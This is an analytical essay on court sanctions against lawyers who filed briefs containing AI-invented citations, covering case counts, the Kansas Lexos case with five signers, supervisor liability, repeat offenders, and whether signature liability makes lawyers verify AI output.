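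Vaquill AI, a legal data company, used the database's file of 12 October 2026 to count the American entries that involve lawyers. It found four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and already 361 from 2026. Of 587 entries, 158 recorded a sum of money and 116 a professional sanction. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest, $110,204, was in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. Some of these sums include the other side's legal fees.

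About a quarter of the lawyers' cases led to a payment, and half of those payments were $3,000 or less. That is unpleasant for a practising lawyer but hardly ruinous. The publicity probably hurts more, because the order names the lawyer and clients can find it online.

Penalties have ranged from mild to severe. In May 2026, a judge in Maine required only a course on AI and clearer procedures at the lawyer's firm. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they asked to correct their brief. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve, after he noticed the fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern.

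Judges have thus based penalties on how honest lawyers were after an error was discovered, as well as on how careful they were beforehand. This makes sense if the aim is to get false law out of the record quickly. It also means that a careless lawyer who apologises well can expect a small fine.

Courts may be imposing money penalties less often. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 97 penalties in 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) and 58 in 668 cases from 2026 up to late July (9%). Her totals include people without lawyers, whom judges often only warn, and some of the 2026 cases may still have been awaiting a final decision on penalties.

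### Five signatures and no check

Newspapers used stand-in editors to keep the real editor out of prison. Law firms have a more innocent version, in which senior lawyers add their names to briefs they haven't read. A patent case in Kansas shows in unusual detail how this happens, because the judge required all five lawyers named on the papers to explain themselves under penalty of perjury.

The co-counsel who drafted the main brief had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, once by telling it to write the order he hoped the judge would issue. He didn't check the results. Relatives of his were dying at the time, and he said he had meant to verify everything before filing. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas lists eleven problems with the brief, including a case that doesn't exist and quotations that appear in none of the cited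 decisions. The table gives each lawyer's role. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* is the source for the local lawyer's fine.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel who drafted it | Used ChatGPT and checked nothing | $5,000, removal from the case and a duty to report himself to his state bars |
| Lead lawyer and head of the firm | Did not read it | $3,000 and an order to introduce checks at the firm |
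| Senior lawyer at the firm | Did not read it; was abroad on holiday | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer who filed it | Read it on the day it was due but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer at the firm | Made small edits; his superiors did not expect him to check the law | None |

The head of the firm pointed out that it banned AI, but the judge wasn't impressed, because nobody enforced the ban and it didn't bind outside co-counsel. She also observed that the lawyers who hadn't read the brief could easily have avoided the risk by not signing it. The junior lawyer had broken the rule too, but she found that his superiors had put him in an "untenable position" and let him off. This partly answers the fear that junior staff will be made scapegoats, since a court that looks at who had power over a document can pass over the most junior person and fine the people above them.

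Looking up eleven citations takes perhaps an hour, so lack of time can't explain why five lawyers let the brief through, though it may explain some of their individual decisions. Four of them assumed that somebody else had done the checking, which is what supporters of a single responsible human predict when many people share a task. But the firm had given one man the job of drafting, reviewing and finalising both papers, and he was the one who used ChatGPT. Naming him as the only responsible person would have stopped the others from assuming that someone else had checked, but it wouldn't have made him more careful.

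### Supervisors who did not read the filing

In Wadsworth v. Walmart, a Wyoming case, a lawyer used his firm's AI tool to write a motion, and eight of the nine cases it cited were invented. Two colleagues, one of them a supervisor, signed the motion without reading it (LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief*). In February 2025 the judge fined the lawyer $3,000 and each colleague $1,000.

In Pennsylvania, a senior lawyer asked a local colleague to sign a junior's memorandum, then had it filed without reading the cases it cited. When the fake cases were discovered, she fired the junior. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania remarked that she hadn't explained why she fired the new lawyer instead of treating the mistake as a lesson. It ordered one of the two signers to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with local lawyers.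 Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another week another AI hallucination sanction with a twist* describes a case elsewhere in which a partner, the only signer, blamed a contract lawyer and the junior who was meant to supervise that lawyer. The court gave her no credit for this.

A supervisor can be liable for a document they did not sign. In *Hill v. Workday* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), an employee of a small law firm signed a letter that cited a nonexistent case. The firm's head, Lenden Webb, was listed on the letter only as one of the lawyers in the lawsuit. The judge held that Webb should have supervised her work, and was plainly annoyed that he had missed a hearing and ignored an order to explain himself. Webb had to pay $1,001, take four hours of training and send the order to every lawyer and paralegal at his firm. California lawyers must report most court fines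 of $1,000 or more to the state bar, which may explain the amount. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) noted that penalties mainly for poor supervision appear to be rare.

### Lawyers who did it again

Punishment or embarrassment does not always teach people to check, even when they have just been caught. Two lawyers in Ohio apologised to a federal judge and promised new safeguards, but further misconduct followed within days, this time connected with a mediation (US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, 2026). The judge fined both and called it the most egregious breach of Rule 11 he had seen in 46 years on the bench, according to *'Almost At A Loss For Words'* (Perez, 2026).

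A corrected brief can contain the same kinds of errors as the original. In June 2026 Masnick described lawyers for an American campaign group who filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. A lawyer in Delaware removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided (Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). Another lawyer knew that a clerk had found made-up quotations in a first draft, asked Claude to fix them and filed the result unread. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven bad quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

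These are selected bad cases, and nobody has published the share of punished lawyers who reoffend. One reason warnings fail may be that lawyers trust AI to check its own work. The lawyer who asked Claude to correct its own quotations took the danger seriously enough to act on it, but he seems to have believed that the second answer was a check. In a case involving the insurer State Farm, a lawyer similarly thought that her AI tool had verified its own citations. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found that research products sold to lawyers gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

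### Does signing make lawyers check?

Judges in these cases seldom had trouble finding someone to hold responsible, and they imposed penalties. Yet errors were still occurring more than three years after a case that nearly every American lawyer has heard of. Hoeflich (2026), a law professor who edits a legal ethics journal, calls their persistence one of the most puzzling effects of generative AI on legal practice.

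The database contains only failures, so we can't conclude from it that the signature does nothing. When a lawyer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, no judge hears of it. Suppose lawyers write 500,000 briefs a year with AI and 2% of the drafts, or 10,000, contain a fake citation. If courts write about every fake that reaches them, 400 decisions would mean that lawyers caught 96% of the faulty drafts. If courts write about only one in ten, 4,000 faulty briefs got through and lawyers caught 60%.

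*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to lawyers, puts the rate at one documented American incident for every 41,000 court cases filed since January 2023. That is reassuring about the courts as a whole, but most of those cases probably involved no AI-written argument, so the rate is little help in estimating how often a lawyer who uses AI lets a fake through.

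AI use was also growing. In surveys by the legal news service Law360 that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is much too small to explain the jump in lawyers' cases from 207 to 361 in less than ten months, but people who already used AI may have used it for more of their work, and opponents have learned to look for fakes. Court decisions also lag behind filings. The Kansas lawyers filed their brief in July 2025, and the judge ruled in February 2026.

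Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he told Robert that better AI tools were largely responsible for the decline. Some of the decline may disappear, because he will probably find more decisions from the summer of 2026. The database held about 712 cases in late December 2025, and adding the 1,390 logged for 2026 gives about 2,100. The actual total is about 230 higher, presumably because he keeps finding older decisions.

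If the decline is real, it is poor evidence that personal liability works, because liability was the same in January as in September. The agent improved in that time, but the person who signs its work may not have. Faults may also have become harder to see. Hicks describes tests in which the strongest models conceded points the client didn't need to, or relied on decisions that a higher court had set aside. Anyone can check whether a case exists, but spotting a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the dispute, and it seldom leads to a court order naming the signer.

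Lawyers also had to sign their briefs long before ChatGPT, so there is no group of comparable lawyers who used AI without having to sign. Researchers who studied auditors' signatures could compare the years before and after the rule. People without a lawyer, who make up most of the database, don't provide an unsigned comparison group either, because they make the same certification under Rule 11. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their firms, but warns that this doesn't establish who errs more often. If lawyers write most of the briefs, as seems likely, they err less often than the public. But they also know what a real citation looks like, so the threat of punishment shouldn't be credited with the whole difference.

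Litigation also makes errors easier to catch, because the other side receives every brief and has a lawyer who can look up the cases and has a reason to attack it. In Kansas, Overstock's lawyers found the fakes, and the judge learned of them only months later. Even so, in 2025 a retired judge overseeing a dispute in California found the invented authorities in a brief persuasive and nearly put them in an order, according to the ABA Journal. When an agent freezes a borrower's account, no opposing lawyer reads the agent's log, so a careless reviewer is much less likely to be caught than a careless lawyer.

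Courts could sample filings to find out how much checking lawyers do, rather than wait for complaints. Each month, a clerk could pick filings at random, run every citation through a database such as CourtListener, which holds more than 18 million, and have a lawyer read a few of the cited cases. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that AI models are getting better at this kind of checking but still make mistakes, so a person would have to confirm each apparent fake. If filers also had to declare whether they had used AI, the court could calculate an error rate for AI-assisted filings.
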